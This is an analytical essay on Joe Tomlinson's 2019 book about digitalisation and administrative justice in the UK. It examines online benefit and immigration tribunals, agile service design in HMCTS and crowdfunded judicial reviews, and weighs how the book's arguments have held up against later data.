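# Joe Tomlinson's "Justice in the Digital State" (2019): its arguments, its reception and how they have held up

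## The book, its background and its framework

Joe Tomlinson's *Justice in the Digital State* (2019) is about how technology was changing the ways people in the UK challenge government decisions about them. Policy Press, an imprint of Bristol University Press, published the 114-page book on 29 May 2019, in paperback and as a free open-access edition. Tomlinson was then teaching public law at King's College London and directing research at the Public Law Project, a legal charity that works on access to justice. He writes in the acknowledgements that a key part of his motivation was watching the charity's staff grapple with the government's plan to digitise courts and tribunals.

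Tomlinson wrote for lawyers, judges, civil servants and campaigners who were encountering these changes one at a time and had no easy way to see them together. He sets out a framework of four issues and applies it in three case studies, and he calls his analysis a starting point.

### One benefit claim

Administrative justice covers how the state makes decisions about people and how people can challenge those decisions. Suppose, for example, that a woman with a long-term illness claims Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. A health professional, usually employed by a private contractor, assesses her. An official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which makes about 12 million benefit decisions each year, then rejects her claim.

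Until 2013, a benefits claimant could appeal straight to a tribunal, a specialist judicial body. Now she must first ask the DWP to reconsider its decision, a step called mandatory reconsideration. The average monthly clearance time in Tomlinson's figures never exceeded 20 days, but only 17% of roughly a million reconsiderations between 2013 and 2016 went the claimant's way. Many people seem to stop at this stage. There were 73% fewer appeals in 2014/15 than the year before, and critics feared that the new step was filtering out good cases along with hopeless ones.

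If she carries on, her appeal goes to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, whose judges are independent of the department. In 2017 the average wait was 20 weeks. Her odds are much better here than at reconsideration, since claimants were winning around 40% of appeals and later as many as 65%. A claimant who gave up after reconsideration had therefore stopped at the stage where she was least likely to win. The success rate at appeal does not prove that the DWP got two decisions in three wrong, because people who persist to a tribunal are not a random sample of those refused, and the DWP says that tribunals often see evidence its officials never had.

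After the tribunal, a claimant can appeal further on points of law. Judicial review is a separate route, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. This would help our claimant if the rules themselves were at fault. In 2017 a court quashed a PIP regulation because it was discriminatory, and the DWP agreed to review the case of everyone receiving the benefit, about 1.6 million people. At the rate of the time, tribunals would have needed a decade to hear that many appeals. But hardly anyone can afford to bring a judicial review. Tom Hickman, a barrister whose estimates Tomlinson uses, put the cost of a substantial two-day case at between £80,000 and £200,000.

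Parliament made a similar change to immigration appeals in 2014, when it replaced many rights of appeal with administrative review, in which the Home Office checks its own decisions. About 49% of appeals had succeeded under the old system. Of the administrative reviews carried out in the UK, 8% succeeded in 2015/16 and 3.4% the following year. Governments had therefore spent several years making tribunals harder to reach before anyone proposed putting them online.

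### Austerity and the 2016 plan

Much of this resulted from the public spending cuts that governments made from 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The justice system took a large share of the cuts, and legal aid, the public money that pays for lawyers, shrank severely. According to Hickman, a person whose whole family had £169.15 or more a week to live on no longer qualified.

On 15 September 2016 the government and the senior judiciary published *Transforming Our Justice System* (Ministry of Justice, 2016). The Legal Education Foundation lists its signatories as Elizabeth Truss, then Lord Chancellor, and two senior judges, Lord Thomas and Sir Ernest Ryder. They promised a "just, proportionate and accessible" system and more than £700 million for courts and tribunals. They also planned to close many of the 400-odd court and tribunal buildings, nearly half of which were in use less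 than half the time, and to spend the proceeds on fewer, more modern ones. Tribunals would become "digital by default", so people would normally use them online, with help for those who could not. Social security appeals would move first. Within 18 months officials would test "continuous online hearings", in which a judge gathers evidence and views from both sides over time instead of holding a single hearing.

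The same document reported that one in ten adults, and one in four disabled adults, had never used the internet. These figures were a warning about that choice, because the tribunal due to go first hears many appeals about disability benefits.

*Justice system reform papers slammed* (2016), a news item from the Legal Action Group (LAG), quotes its former director Roger Smith's criticism of the plan: "Seldom have I seen such a low-quality paper." Smith feared that saving money came before delivering services. The Ministry of Justice's consultation, also called *Transforming our justice system* (2016), drew 790 responses, but ministers had asked about only three things: help for people who struggle with technology, automatic online convictions for minor offences, and who should sit on tribunal panels. They did not ask whether tribunals should move online at all. Tomlinson thought the 2016 vision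 was very ambitious but lacked detail.

### The functional approach

Tomlinson takes what he calls a functionalist approach. He assumes that administrative justice is fundamentally a social activity, something people do together through the state, and that it should change as society changes. In his view, law should enable government to act as well as restrain it, and understanding the system requires studying officials, internal reviews and tribunals as well as what judges say in the higher courts.

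The legal theorist Martin Loughlin divided thinking about public law into two broad styles, normativism and functionalism. Normativists hold that rights come before the state and that the law's main job is to protect them from it, while functionalists hold that rights come from the state. *Theorizing Administrative Law* (2018), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, describes the functionalists of the 1930s, who trusted experts in government to build a better society and saw the common law as an obstacle. One of them, Ivor Jennings, dismissed the rule of law as "a rule of action for Whigs".

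Tomlinson also quotes Jennings, but for the milder view that public lawyers should advise on the technical means of making policy efficient and doing justice to individuals. He does not share earlier functionalists' contempt for legal principle. Later in the book he worries that officials who design services around users' wishes will neglect fair procedure, and he cites a Supreme Court warning against treating the courts as a public service like any other. He keeps mainly functionalism's approach to research, which is sensible for this subject because a scholar who read only the law reports would learn almost nothing about the million people who went through mandatory reconsideration.

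### Evidence, politics, models and design

The first of the four issues is evidence. Tomlinson complains that British public law research is "heavy on insight and light on descriptive accounts" of what happens inside the system. For example, nobody had systematically studied why successful immigration appeals succeed, though it was possible to find out. Lord Justice Jackson spent years reviewing the costs of civil litigation, including judicial review, with remarkably little data on how those costs fall. Tomlinson contrasts law with medicine, which was rebuilt on evidence over the last century, and suggests in a footnote that researchers might run randomised trials of online procedures. Ryder, himself a judge, similarly said in 2018 that reform could no longer rest on one judge's anecdotes or impressions.

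Tomlinson does not expect too much of data, writing that "we cannot hope to measure our way out of making value judgements". He also does not always meet his own standard. In his review of the book, Michael Adler (2020) noted that its figures for the growth of crowdfunding are not broken down, so readers cannot tell how much of the money went to judicial review. Tomlinson would presumably reply that this gap proves his point. It does, but it also leaves his chapter on crowdfunding short of facts.

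Because measurement can't settle every question, Tomlinson turns next to politics, by which he means a view about what outcomes a society and its government should pursue. This is much broader than party loyalty. Some people care most about good administration for its own sake, others about the legal profession or limits on ministers, and he thinks even arguments based on the rule of law involve political preferences. Such preferences affect how people judge the fall in immigration appeals received by the tribunal, from 43,750 in the first quarter of 2009/10 to 11,864 in the same quarter of 2018/19. A minister who wanted fewer and quicker disputes would see the fall as a success, while someone who thinks an independent judge should check the Home Office would see it as a failure, and better statistics would not settle their disagreement.

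Tomlinson uses "models", the least obvious of the four, to mean the concepts people use when they talk about the system. He separates concepts used to assess the system from those used to describe it. In a 1998 lecture, the scholar Martin Partington listed twelve key concepts of administrative justice, including transparency and secrecy, openness and confidentiality. If such a list is used as a standard, someone has to decide which concept takes priority when they conflict, and Tomlinson says that concepts used this way are political claims in different words. The best-known descriptive concepts come from Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar who studied disability benefit decisions in the 1980s and distinguished rival ideals of a good decision, such as the accurate application of rules and the judgement of a professional.

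Descriptive models can go out of date. Tomlinson's cautionary example is A.V. Dicey, the Victorian jurist who denied that England had any administrative law and later had to retreat, at least in part, as contrary evidence accumulated. Lawyers who force a digital state into old categories risk the same embarrassment, so they should be ready to revise those categories or drop them. Adler, who had expanded Mashaw's scheme to six models, replaced one of them in his review. His "consumerist" model became a "user" model, in which decisions aim to meet users' needs, claimants and IT staff account for the service by producing it together, and the remedy when things go wrong is a new prototype. The model neatly describes how digital teams think. It also shows that they might overlook people whose PIP claims the department has already refused, since a better prototype doesn't help them.

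Tomlinson is most pessimistic about the last issue, design. He draws on the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner's idea that people demand that any administrative body do its job successfully (efficacy), answer to the public will (responsiveness), and fit the basic commitments of their society (coherence). According to Teubner, a redesign that improves one of these will almost certainly damage at least one of the others. For example, a department might resolve disputes faster by dropping oral hearings, but violate the commitment to let people be heard.

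Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, describes a related dilemma in American administrative law. Courts and politicians can hold officials to fixed rules, but doing so tends to stifle experiment and informal problem-solving. Loosening the rules revives the old worry about unaccountable officials. The phrase in Mashaw's title comes from the last sentence of a 1975 article by Richard Stewart, which Tomlinson quotes in his conclusion.

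"Almost certainly" looks too strong. Such trade-offs are hardest to avoid in a system that already runs well, and British tribunals were not running well in 2019. Tomlinson describes lost paper files and appellants who heard nothing for weeks. Texting appellants about the progress of their appeals makes a tribunal more efficient and more responsive, with no obvious harm to its fundamental commitments. Teubner's three demands are more useful as a guide to where damage might occur than as a law of how institutions behave.

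Tomlinson argues that because design is difficult, technologists have "no special authority" over how public institutions should work, beyond the purely technical questions. He describes technology as a new building material and likens it to the contracting-out of public services in the 1980s, which was a new method rather than a new end. He is surely right about authority, since whether a claimant gets to speak to a judge is not a software question. The comparison with building materials is shakier, because he says in the same chapter that technology brings its own methods and politics, often hidden ones. If it does, lawyers cannot keep control of a design just by insisting on it, and have to understand the technology well enough to notice when an engineer has made a legal choice.

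### What the framework leaves open

Suppose online hearings cut the average wait for a benefit appeal from 20 weeks to two, and the claimants' success rate drops from 65% to 55%. (Officials in 2019 hoped for the two-week wait; the fall in success is invented.) An analyst using Tomlinson's framework would first find out whether the drop came from the new procedure or from weaker cases that people now found easy to bring. She would expect ministers and welfare advisers to interpret the result differently. She would also ask whether "hearing" was still the right word for what took place, and which value had been sacrificed for speed. She would still not know whether to keep the online hearings, because the framework's four issues don't determine how many weeks of waiting are worth one wrongly refused claim.

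Tomlinson says in his conclusion that he offers a framework for analysis and "not an overarching prescriptive theory", and that generalisations about administrative justice are "often unhelpful and rarely true". But if values are only politics, his framework gives him no grounds for preferring fair procedure to convenience. Yet he does prefer it, or at least wants officials to think hard before they give it up. His practical recommendations largely avoid this problem. He mostly asks government to collect data, publish research and test processes from end to end, which people can support even if they disagree about the purpose of the welfare state.

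The four issues also apply to reforms that are not digital, such as a new paper appeal form. Tomlinson would probably welcome this point, since he insists that digitalisation is part of the ordinary work of public lawyers and not a separate specialism.

Tomlinson applies the framework to three developments: the use of online crowdfunding to pay for judicial reviews, the move of tribunals online, and the spread through the civil service of "agile" design, a way of building services in small steps and testing each version with users. He chose them for their variety. Government imposed online tribunals from above, crowdfunding grew from below, and agile design changes how officials think as much as the procedures they follow. He deliberately left out the use of software to make official decisions about people, describing it in a footnote on the third page as an important area that needs detailed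 study elsewhere.

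## Online tribunals: the book's case and the later record

Tomlinson titled his chapter on tribunals "The tribunals gamble". The government was closing hearing centres and cutting about 5,000 court staff, betting that technology could give people more access to justice for much less money. Closing a building saves money whether or not the software that replaces it works, so most of the risk fell on people bringing appeals.

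### Tribunals before the reforms

Tomlinson thought the move to online tribunals was riskier because ministers had spent years moving disputes away from judges. Benefit and immigration appeals had both fallen by nearly three-quarters, and people won far less often in internal reviews than before a judge.

In immigration cases, part of that gap comes from the rules. A tribunal can look at new evidence, but a Home Office reviewer generally could not, so an applicant who had since found a missing document might win an appeal but lose a review. Tomlinson has better evidence of poor decisions than the success rates. Sir Ernest Ryder, the senior tribunals judge, said that 60% of benefit cases were "no-brainers" in which nothing in the law or the facts would let the DWP win. The immigration inspectorate found that untrained, temporary staff with little or no experience of immigration law were carrying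 out reviews.

The sharp fall in the number of immigration appeals had not made them quicker, and in 2017 they took 51 weeks on average. Online tribunals were supposed to reduce this delay, but nobody had established its causes. Tomlinson considers several explanations, including fewer lawyers and too few judges, but does not settle on any.

### From paper file to online conversation

Under the old system, a woman appealing against the refusal of her PIP claim posted a form, and HMCTS created a paper file. Officials passed evidence back and forth by hand. She usually had no contact with the DWP or the judge until the hearing, where the judge questioned her and then issued a short binding decision.

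In the online model she would lodge the appeal on a website, which would automatically share her documents with the department and the tribunal. She would get plain-language updates on her case by text and email. The largest change was the continuous online hearing, in which a judge could exchange messages with both sides and decide easy cases without waiting for a hearing date. Tomlinson reports that this was expected to cut most appeals from an average of 20 weeks to one or two.

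This hope rested partly on the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, where online messages had narrowed disputes quickly and cheaply. But a PIP appeal often depends on how an illness affects someone's daily life, which is harder to settle by message than a parking fine. HMCTS nevertheless started with benefits, the largest jurisdiction and one with many vulnerable appellants. Tomlinson describes the spirit of this choice as "if we can do it there, we can do it anywhere".

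### Hopes, fears and design choices

Enthusiasts expected shorter waits, less stress and no need to take a day off work for a hearing. More surprisingly, they also argued that online appeals might become cheaper than internal review, which would give departments a reason to want tribunals back. Cynics expected more mistakes in complex cases and lower success rates, since results already differed a lot between appeals decided on paper and those heard orally. They also worried that a tribunal on the gov.uk website would look like part of the government it was judging. Tomlinson thought both camps were largely speculating, and he turned to the choices that would determine which was right.

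One question was which appeals should go online. The government promised that nobody would have to use the online process, but it had not said what would happen to cases that depended on whether the judge believed the appellant. Video hearings raised the same problem. They were uncontroversial in appeals on points of law, where lawyers do nearly all the talking, but judges who have to establish facts often rely on how a person gives evidence as well as on what they say.

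Some people could not or would not use the internet for something this important. The Ministry of Justice promised them "assisted digital" help by telephone, web chat or in person, and said it would keep paper forms. Tomlinson saw that this help could also fail if few people used it or if helpers gave unregulated legal advice. He also wondered how a fast online appeal would work alongside a paper-based reconsideration, which might come to look obsolete.

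Tomlinson named two risks to efficiency. Appealing might become so easy that the tribunal could not handle the number of cases, or too few people might switch to the online system, leaving HMCTS to run two systems side by side. Ryder had described a version of the second problem at Money Claim Online, a debt claims service dating from 2001. When a user pressed "submit", a civil servant printed the form and made up a paper file.

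Tomlinson recommends that government collect data on online appeals and assisted digital coherently and publish it, and that it commission and enable continuing research, open to outsiders, into how the new tribunals work in practice. These requests are modest, and they are the easiest part of the chapter to check seven years later.

### The trial of continuous online hearings

HMCTS tested the new kind of hearing, by then called continuous online resolution, with PIP appellants between July 2019 and February 2020. According to Benefits and Work's *Online appeal system scrapped before it begins*, a panel read the papers, put written questions to the appellant online and gave a preliminary view of what she should receive. If she and the DWP both accepted that view, the case ended. Otherwise it went to an ordinary hearing.

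HMCTS had planned for 1,000 appellants, but only 254 accepted the invitation. Of their cases, 145 were suitable, and panels resolved 69 online, increasing the award in 68. The procedure almost guaranteed this result, because an appellant whom the panel offered nothing had every reason to refuse and go to a hearing. We therefore can't judge from the pilot whether online decisions are more or less generous. It does show that a quick offer puts pressure on appellants, some of whom accepted less than they thought they deserved because they felt they had waited long enough.

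The experiment ended because it used too many resources. According to the Law Gazette, an internal evaluation found that each case took about six times as much administrative resource as a conventional hearing and more than twice as much of the judges' time. Staff had to select cases and do many tasks that the software did not automate. Better software might have reduced this work, but it would not have produced more suitable cases. The evaluators had also been advised that excluding appellants who needed interpreters might be unlawful. Tomlinson told the newspaper that the evaluation was "the biggest red flag yet" about how HMCTS was carrying out its reforms.

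HMCTS did not develop the system further. The remaining benefit reforms put the form, the evidence and the case file online, but left the hearing and the queue for it largely unchanged. That removed the main reason to expect decisions in a week or two.

The immigration tribunal changed faster, and with less testing. The Law Gazette reported that HMCTS had piloted an online procedure there in 2019 with a small number of appeals. Just before the first Covid-19 lockdown, a practice direction required most appellants to start their cases online. The Public Law Project, where Tomlinson directed research, traced many of the difficulties lawyers had during the pandemic to problems left unfixed after the pilot. An HMCTS *Fact sheet* reports around 90,000 online immigration appeals from January 2019, almost 90% of those lodged, with about a quarter of cases settled without a hearing. That settlement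 rate is the closest the reforms came to the early resolution that enthusiasts wanted, although it is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases would have settled under the paper system.

### Longer waits, and why

By early 2026 the tribunals for benefit and immigration appeals were both slower than in 2017. A benefit appeal took around eight months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026), and well over 100,000 cases were waiting. EIN, an information service on immigration law, put the immigration backlog at 139,000, up 86% in a year, with appeals taking 58 weeks on average.

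Benefit appeals have recently surged in the way Tomlinson described, but too late for the online form to be the main cause. People lodged 45,000 benefit appeals in January to March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, and *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* records a rise of 55% for the following quarter. Keeton, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *Probate, financial remedy, OCMC and SSCS data update*, show that 86–88% of PIP appeals were already arriving online from late 2022, so appealing had been about as easy for years before the jump. *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026) also reports that new benefit appeals rose by 10% over 2025/26 while completed ones fell by 14%, a fall that an easier form cannot explain.

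It is just as hard to show that going online made appeals quicker. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025), by the consultancies Frontier Economics and IFF Research, analysed more than 500,000 PIP appeals and 78,000 about Universal Credit, surveyed 1,001 users, and interviewed appellants, staff and judges. It could draw no firm conclusion about whether the reform had changed how long cases took or how they ended.

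The pandemic was the main difficulty in judging the software's effect. The share of PIP appeals lodged online rose from 39% at the end of 2019 to 70% by the second quarter of 2020, which coincided with lockdown, not with any new feature of the service. The DWP also relaxed its requirements for benefits during this period. There were fewer refusals to appeal against, the department settled more appeals in the claimant's favour, and waiting times fell before rising again from mid-2021. Someone who compared 2018 with early 2021 would credit the software with improvements that were partly due to fewer refusals, while a comparison with 2026 would lead them to blame it for a large increase in new cases.

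Keeton and colleagues report that PIP waits started to fall in late 2018, well before the pandemic and soon after people could first appeal online. But the Legal Education Foundation counted only about 3,300 online appeals in the last six months of that year, when the tribunal was receiving around 150,000 appeals a year. That was too few to change the average wait much.

Keeton and colleagues also found that paper appeals had been slower than online ones since the start of 2021. This too is weak evidence for the reform, because HMCTS has scanned paper PIP appeals into the same digital system since August 2019, so staff now handle both kinds on screen. Some of the remaining difference may come from who still uses paper.

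Pilling, Hepner and colleagues (2026), in *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report*, are more positive. They find strong evidence that digitalisation helped make the system just, proportionate and accessible for the public, and say that cases generally became quicker. But they studied the civil and family courts as well as tribunals, and their evidence includes divorce and probate, which for most people are closer to form-filling than to a dispute. Their verdict can't safely be applied to a tribunal where a sick person has to win an argument with a government department.

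### Remote hearings and people without the internet

Remote hearings helped tribunals keep working during the pandemic and stayed in wide use afterwards, even in tribunals that HMCTS had left out of its reforms. The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) describes benefits such as less travel and easier attendance for people with caring responsibilities. It also describes problems such as unreliable technology and the difficulty of speaking privately to a representative during a hearing. HMCTS had meanwhile ended the project to build its own video service and still relied on a platform meant to be temporary.

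Nobody knows whether appellants lose more often by video, as the cynics feared. HMCTS does not routinely collect consistent data on how hearings take place, so the council's working group had to use published hearing lists to get a rough idea. Claimants won 60% of benefit hearings in early 2026, compared with 65% in Tomlinson's book, but the types of benefit under appeal have changed since then and the figure combines every kind of hearing.

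Help for people without internet access or skills came slowly. The Public Law Project (2021) found that face-to-face support was still a pilot four years after it began. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, 68% of the support appointments concerned benefit appeals, where Tomlinson had expected the need to be. Pilling and colleagues say that the later National Digital Support Service has helped people who might otherwise be excluded, but in 2025 the Ministry of Justice's evaluators still recommended that HMCTS publicise it better. They also found that younger, richer and healthier appellants were more likely to remember using the online service. This is a concern because the tribunal mostly hears from people who are ill, disabled or poor.

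### Parallel systems and internal review

Tomlinson's other efficiency risk, that too few people would switch, did not happen, but HMCTS still ended up paying for parallel systems. Pilling and colleagues found that across the reforms it had underestimated how hard it would be to connect new software to old. It kept many older systems running because the new ones could not handle every case, and doing so took more time and money than planned. The Administrative Justice Council heard that too many appeals begun online still had to move to an offline process, for example because no one could correct an error or add a representative online. DWP and HMCTS staff told the ministry's evaluators that this was rare in benefit cases, and without a count it is hard to know who is right.

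A claimant still needs a mandatory reconsideration notice before she can appeal online. The DWP considered modernising the reconsideration process, but it dropped its plan for a PIP trial, according to Stuart's post on the welfare advice forum rightsnet, *DWP decides not to run project to test digital mandatory reconsiderations process*.

Tomlinson did not anticipate how slow immigration reviews would become. He doubted that they were fair but accepted that they were quick, typically taking a few weeks. The Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026) gives an average of 362 days in 2024, against a target of 28. In 2013, before reviews replaced these appeals, a comparable appeal to a tribunal took 16 weeks to reach a hearing. The Home Office attributes the delay to international crises and to the EU Settlement Scheme for European residents, whose cases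 averaged 523 days and required staff to assess new evidence. Those cases explain much of the delay, but applicants still lost the speed they had been given in place of an independent judge.

The Home Office still estimates that the policy saved taxpayers £182 million between 2014 and 2024. It assumes that everyone who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed, so the saving is smaller if some would not have.

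### The bill and the evaluation

The reform programme formally closed in March 2025, after nine years and £1.3 billion. The National Audit Office's *Progress on courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023) notes that by the 2019 audit HMCTS had already delayed the end date by three years, to December 2023. HMCTS also cut the programme from more than 50 projects to 40 and dropped nine tribunals from it, including those for mental health and special educational needs. Its chief executive, Nick Goodwin, conceded in New Law Journal's *Court modernisation programme ends after nine years* that the programme had taken longer, cost more and not delivered everything HMCTS had envisaged.

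The savings figures for the reforms are forecasts. By 2023 HMCTS expected to save £2 billion over the lifetime of the reforms, £310 million less than it had expected in 2019, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS reform programme is making progress but has put avoidable pressure*. HMCTS had also put back the start of regular yearly savings to 2025-26.

The ministry partly met Tomlinson's call for research, and it deserves some credit for paying outside consultancies to study the benefit tribunal and publishing their inconclusive findings. But the work came late. Pilling and colleagues, who are ministry researchers, report that HMCTS lacked the baseline data to compare the old services with the new. The public learned the full cost of continuous online resolution only through a freedom of information request by a researcher at the Public Law Project.

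His call for published data was less successful. HMCTS issued no formal data strategy until 2022, six years into the programme, and the Administrative Justice Council still found public reporting limited in 2026. The most serious gap is in data on people who drop out. Appellants withdrew 28% of immigration cases in July to September 2025, and HMCTS does not systematically record why. Some will have won a concession from the Home Office, while others may have given up because of the wait or the website. High satisfaction scores are little help here because user surveys are unlikely to include people who never managed to lodge an appeal.

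So far the ministry has studied mainly the technology and has not reported on what people lost when court buildings closed. It plans to publish the rest of its evaluation in 2027, covering remote hearings, support services and the court closures.

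## User-centred design and crowdfunded court cases

Parliament had little say in how the online tribunals would work. Ministers ran the reform as an operational project that needed few changes to the law, so civil servants made most of the detailed decisions. Tomlinson therefore devotes a chapter to agile design, the method they used.

### How agile design works

Under the older "waterfall" method, officials planned a whole system in advance, relying on their own judgement of what the department needed. When they considered the public, they mostly worked out what a rational user would require. Government computer projects often ran late, went over budget or collapsed, and Tomlinson quotes a description of the UK as "ground zero for IT management failures".

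In 2011 the government created the Government Digital Service, a Cabinet Office unit responsible for digital strategy across all departments. Its staff copied the working habits of technology companies and wrote a standard for public online services that required teams to research users' needs and revise their work often. The United States, Canada and Australia set up similar units. But the British unit started with easy problems, and the National Audit Office found in 2017 that it had struggled with more complicated programmes. Tribunals are complicated too, because they involve judges, evidence and a government department on the other side.

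HMCTS adopted a version of the method with four stages. In discovery, a team finds out what users need, what it should measure and what constraints it faces. In alpha, it builds a prototype and tests it with users. In beta, it expands the service and opens it to the public. In the live stage, it keeps improving the service. A team designing the PIP appeal form might learn in discovery, for example, that people misplace their mandatory reconsideration notice. It could try different ways of asking about the notice in alpha, and see in beta whether fewer people give up at that question.

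This approach reveals mistakes earlier than waterfall planning does, while they are still small. HMCTS was able to drop continuous online resolution after a small pilot, whereas a department following a waterfall plan might have launched it nationally. Testing also lets designers hear from appellants themselves, who previously had much less influence than lawyers.

### What 68 people can show

The best evidence of how HMCTS used the method comes from a freedom of information request about the social security tribunal. Between June 2017 and October 2018, its team ran seven rounds of discovery research and eight rounds of alpha testing. The testing involved 68 people: 29 appellants, 26 judges, two medical tribunal members, ten DWP staff and one claimants' representative. Thirteen of the 17 sessions took place in London.

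Numbers like these are enough to find out whether a form confuses many people. If one appellant in ten would stumble over a question, there is about a 95% chance that at least one person in a random group of 29 would. But the 29 are unlikely to have all seen the same version. If they were spread evenly over eight rounds, there were three or four per round, and a group of four would miss that problem about two times in three. Probably none of the 29 would have a difficulty that affected one appellant in a hundred, but across the tribunal's 150,000 or so appeals a year, it could affect 1,500 people.

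The tests also could not show whether appellants would lose more often online, because the participants were trying out a prototype and no judge was deciding their appeals. Oddly, the record shows only one representative. An experienced welfare adviser has seen many appeals go wrong, and could have warned the team about problems that most appellants meet only once. HMCTS also ran surveys, but Tomlinson could find out little about them.

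### Users' wishes and fair procedure

Tomlinson sorts opinion about agile design into four camps, including evangelicals, moderate advocates and sceptics. The evangelicals expect it to revolutionise administrative justice, and some might call it a form of democratic participation. Moderate advocates such as Lorne Sossin, a Canadian legal scholar, think that designing tribunals around their users would improve them, but see this as building on ideas that academics have long promoted. Sceptics suspect that agile is mostly new jargon for ordinary reform, and that the jargon may obscure policy decisions.

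The anti-designers think the method could do real damage. Tomlinson's example is the American scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that designers build political preferences into technology, where the usual forms of accountability don't easily apply. Once a choice is part of the software, people stop seeing it as a choice. "Anti-designers" is an odd label for Mulligan and Bamberger, since their article is called *Saving Governance-by-Design* and covers far more than agile methods, but their argument still applies to tribunals. If an appeal form has no box for requesting an oral hearing, fewer people will probably ask for one, and no minister will have had to defend that result in Parliament.

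Tomlinson's view is closest to Sossin's. Tomlinson welcomes users' voices, but worries that designers will give too much weight to speed and convenience and too little to fair procedure. The PIP claimant can report to a researcher that exchanging messages with a judge was quick and saved her a bus fare, but it is harder for her to know that the judge would have asked a better question after watching her struggle to stand up. People usually notice delay more readily than unfairness, so a team that relies on their comments will be better at reducing delay.

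Users also have no influence over the largest decisions. Ministers fix the budget and the policy before testing starts, so appellants can affect how an online appeal works but not whether appeals go online. Outside observers complained that HMCTS had not consulted enough, while the government felt it had been consulting constantly. The observers had the better case, because HMCTS had talked to users in private about narrow questions, and this could not replace a public debate about the reform.

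Tomlinson recommends three inexpensive remedies. The first is for HMCTS to test processes from end to end, because a team that perfects one screen at a time may never see how the parts fit together. For a benefit appeal, this would ideally include mandatory reconsideration, but the DWP runs that stage and HMCTS can't redesign it. He also suggests appointing expert advisers to particular projects, or writing a good governance standard for use alongside the Government Digital Service's own. The new standard looks like the better option, because a team can ignore advisers more easily than a test it has to pass before launch.

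Finally, he wants government to publish its design research, at least in summary. Outsiders need it while they can still influence the result. The Ministry of Justice's later evaluations don't meet this need, because they mainly examine services after they are introduced.

### Paying for a judicial review

User-centred design has little to offer people who never go to court but depend on what courts decide. In 2017 Lord Reed, a Supreme Court judge, criticised the assumption that courts are valuable only to the people who appear before them and those paid to take part. The PIP ruling of the same year mattered to far more people than took part in the case. Tomlinson devotes another chapter to people who raise money online to pay for such cases.

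A claimant in a judicial review pays her own lawyers and, if she loses, may have to pay the government's as well. Legal aid covers only some kinds of case, and applicants have to pass tests on their means and the merits of their claim. "No win, no fee" agreements rarely solve the problem, because since 2013 a winning claimant has had to pay her lawyer's success fee herself, and judicial review seldom produces damages to pay it from. Hickman estimated that even a very simple case with a two-hour hearing cost £8,000 to £10,000. A claimant also typically has only three months to start her case.

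CrowdJustice, a fundraising website that began in 2014, offered another way to pay. A claimant who had instructed a lawyer could post a description of her case with a target and a deadline. The site collected the pledges only if they reached the target, then deducted a fee of 6% plus VAT and sent the rest to her solicitor. On £10,000, the fee and 20% VAT came to £720, leaving £9,280 for the case. That would roughly cover the very simple hearing in Hickman's example, provided the claimant won. Some campaigns raised far more. Five junior doctors who challenged new contracts set an initial target of £90,000 and raised £337,452, according to CrowdJustice.

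Before crowdfunding, a few expert organisations such as Liberty and Greenpeace brought many of the cases that aimed to change public policy. They litigated carefully, partly because they answered to boards and members. Tomlinson calls this a "closed" model and suggests that crowdfunding may be replacing it with an "open" one, in which many more people can sue. His main example of a newcomer is the Good Law Project, which the tax barrister Jolyon Maugham built on crowdfunded cases about Brexit and other political issues. Tomlinson thinks an open model would bring new causes to court, but that litigants might be less careful and that it would do little for unpopular claimants such as prisoners.

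Tomlinson proposed that regulators set basic ethical standards for lawyers in crowdfunded cases, because lawyers have the most power over how those cases proceed. He also warned that the government might restrict judicial review, which it designs and constantly has to defend itself against. He found it "difficult to imagine a clamp down of some kind not happening" if many crowdfunded cases were badly managed.

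### Who raised the money

Guy (2023), in *Mobilising the Market*, examined 413 CrowdJustice pages that sought money for judicial reviews, the great majority of those on the site. Donors had given £9.16 million. The median page raised £8,046, while 52 pages raised about 60% of the money. The entrepreneur Simon Dolan raised the most, eventually collecting £427,307 for an unsuccessful challenge to the Covid-19 lockdown. Although 88% of pages reached their initial target, this often paid only for a lawyer's early advice. Just 78 reached the larger "stretch" target, which claimants commonly set for a full hearing.

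Fears that crowdfunding would flood the courts with hopeless claims look exaggerated. Guy traced 330 separate cases that had finished. Judges are supposed to refuse permission to unarguable claims, and they granted it in 129 of these cases and refused it in 54. At least 93 claimants, or 28%, got a good result, including 37 who won concessions before the permission stage. Another 110 dropped out before that stage without gaining anything, some because their lawyers advised them to stop. Many of the weakest claims were probably among those dropped, so the permission figures make crowdfunded claims look somewhat stronger than they were.

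The claimants fit the open model. Excluding 47 pages about a single household, 316 of the remaining 366 crowdfunding pages came from people or groups who had started fewer than three judicial reviews. They also raised most of the money. Inexperienced campaigners with national aims raised £5.4 million, compared with £2.1 million for established national organisations.

Guy says this echoes Tomlinson's suggestion, but it is weak evidence of a shift. An organisation like Liberty has other sources of income, so a crowdfunding site was always likely to attract newcomers. To show that public interest litigation as a whole has opened up, a researcher would need to compare all such cases before and after 2014, crowdfunded or not. Many newcomers also hired experienced law firms such as Leigh Day, which may have preserved some of the old discipline.

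Crowdfunding has also helped some kinds of claimant much more than others. Planning and environmental disputes made up 35% of the pages and immigration only 7%, although immigration is usually the largest category of judicial review. Guy thinks better access to legal aid explains most of the shortage of individual cases. But one man who wanted to challenge visa fees and keep his family together could not raise enough to proceed. A PIP claimant whose case affected nobody else would have the same difficulty interesting strangers.

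### The clampdown and the Good Law Project

The government did move against judicial review. In 2020 it set up an independent review of administrative law. Guy reports a widely held view that ministers acted partly because they disliked losing two crowdfunded cases about Brexit. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which followed, was more modest than many lawyers had feared.

Judges responded more directly to the way campaigners ran their cases. After Dolan's lawyers filed excessively long documents, the Court of Appeal asked the committee that writes court rules to consider how to discourage this. That is close to what Tomlinson predicted, except that the pressure came from the courts, not ministers.

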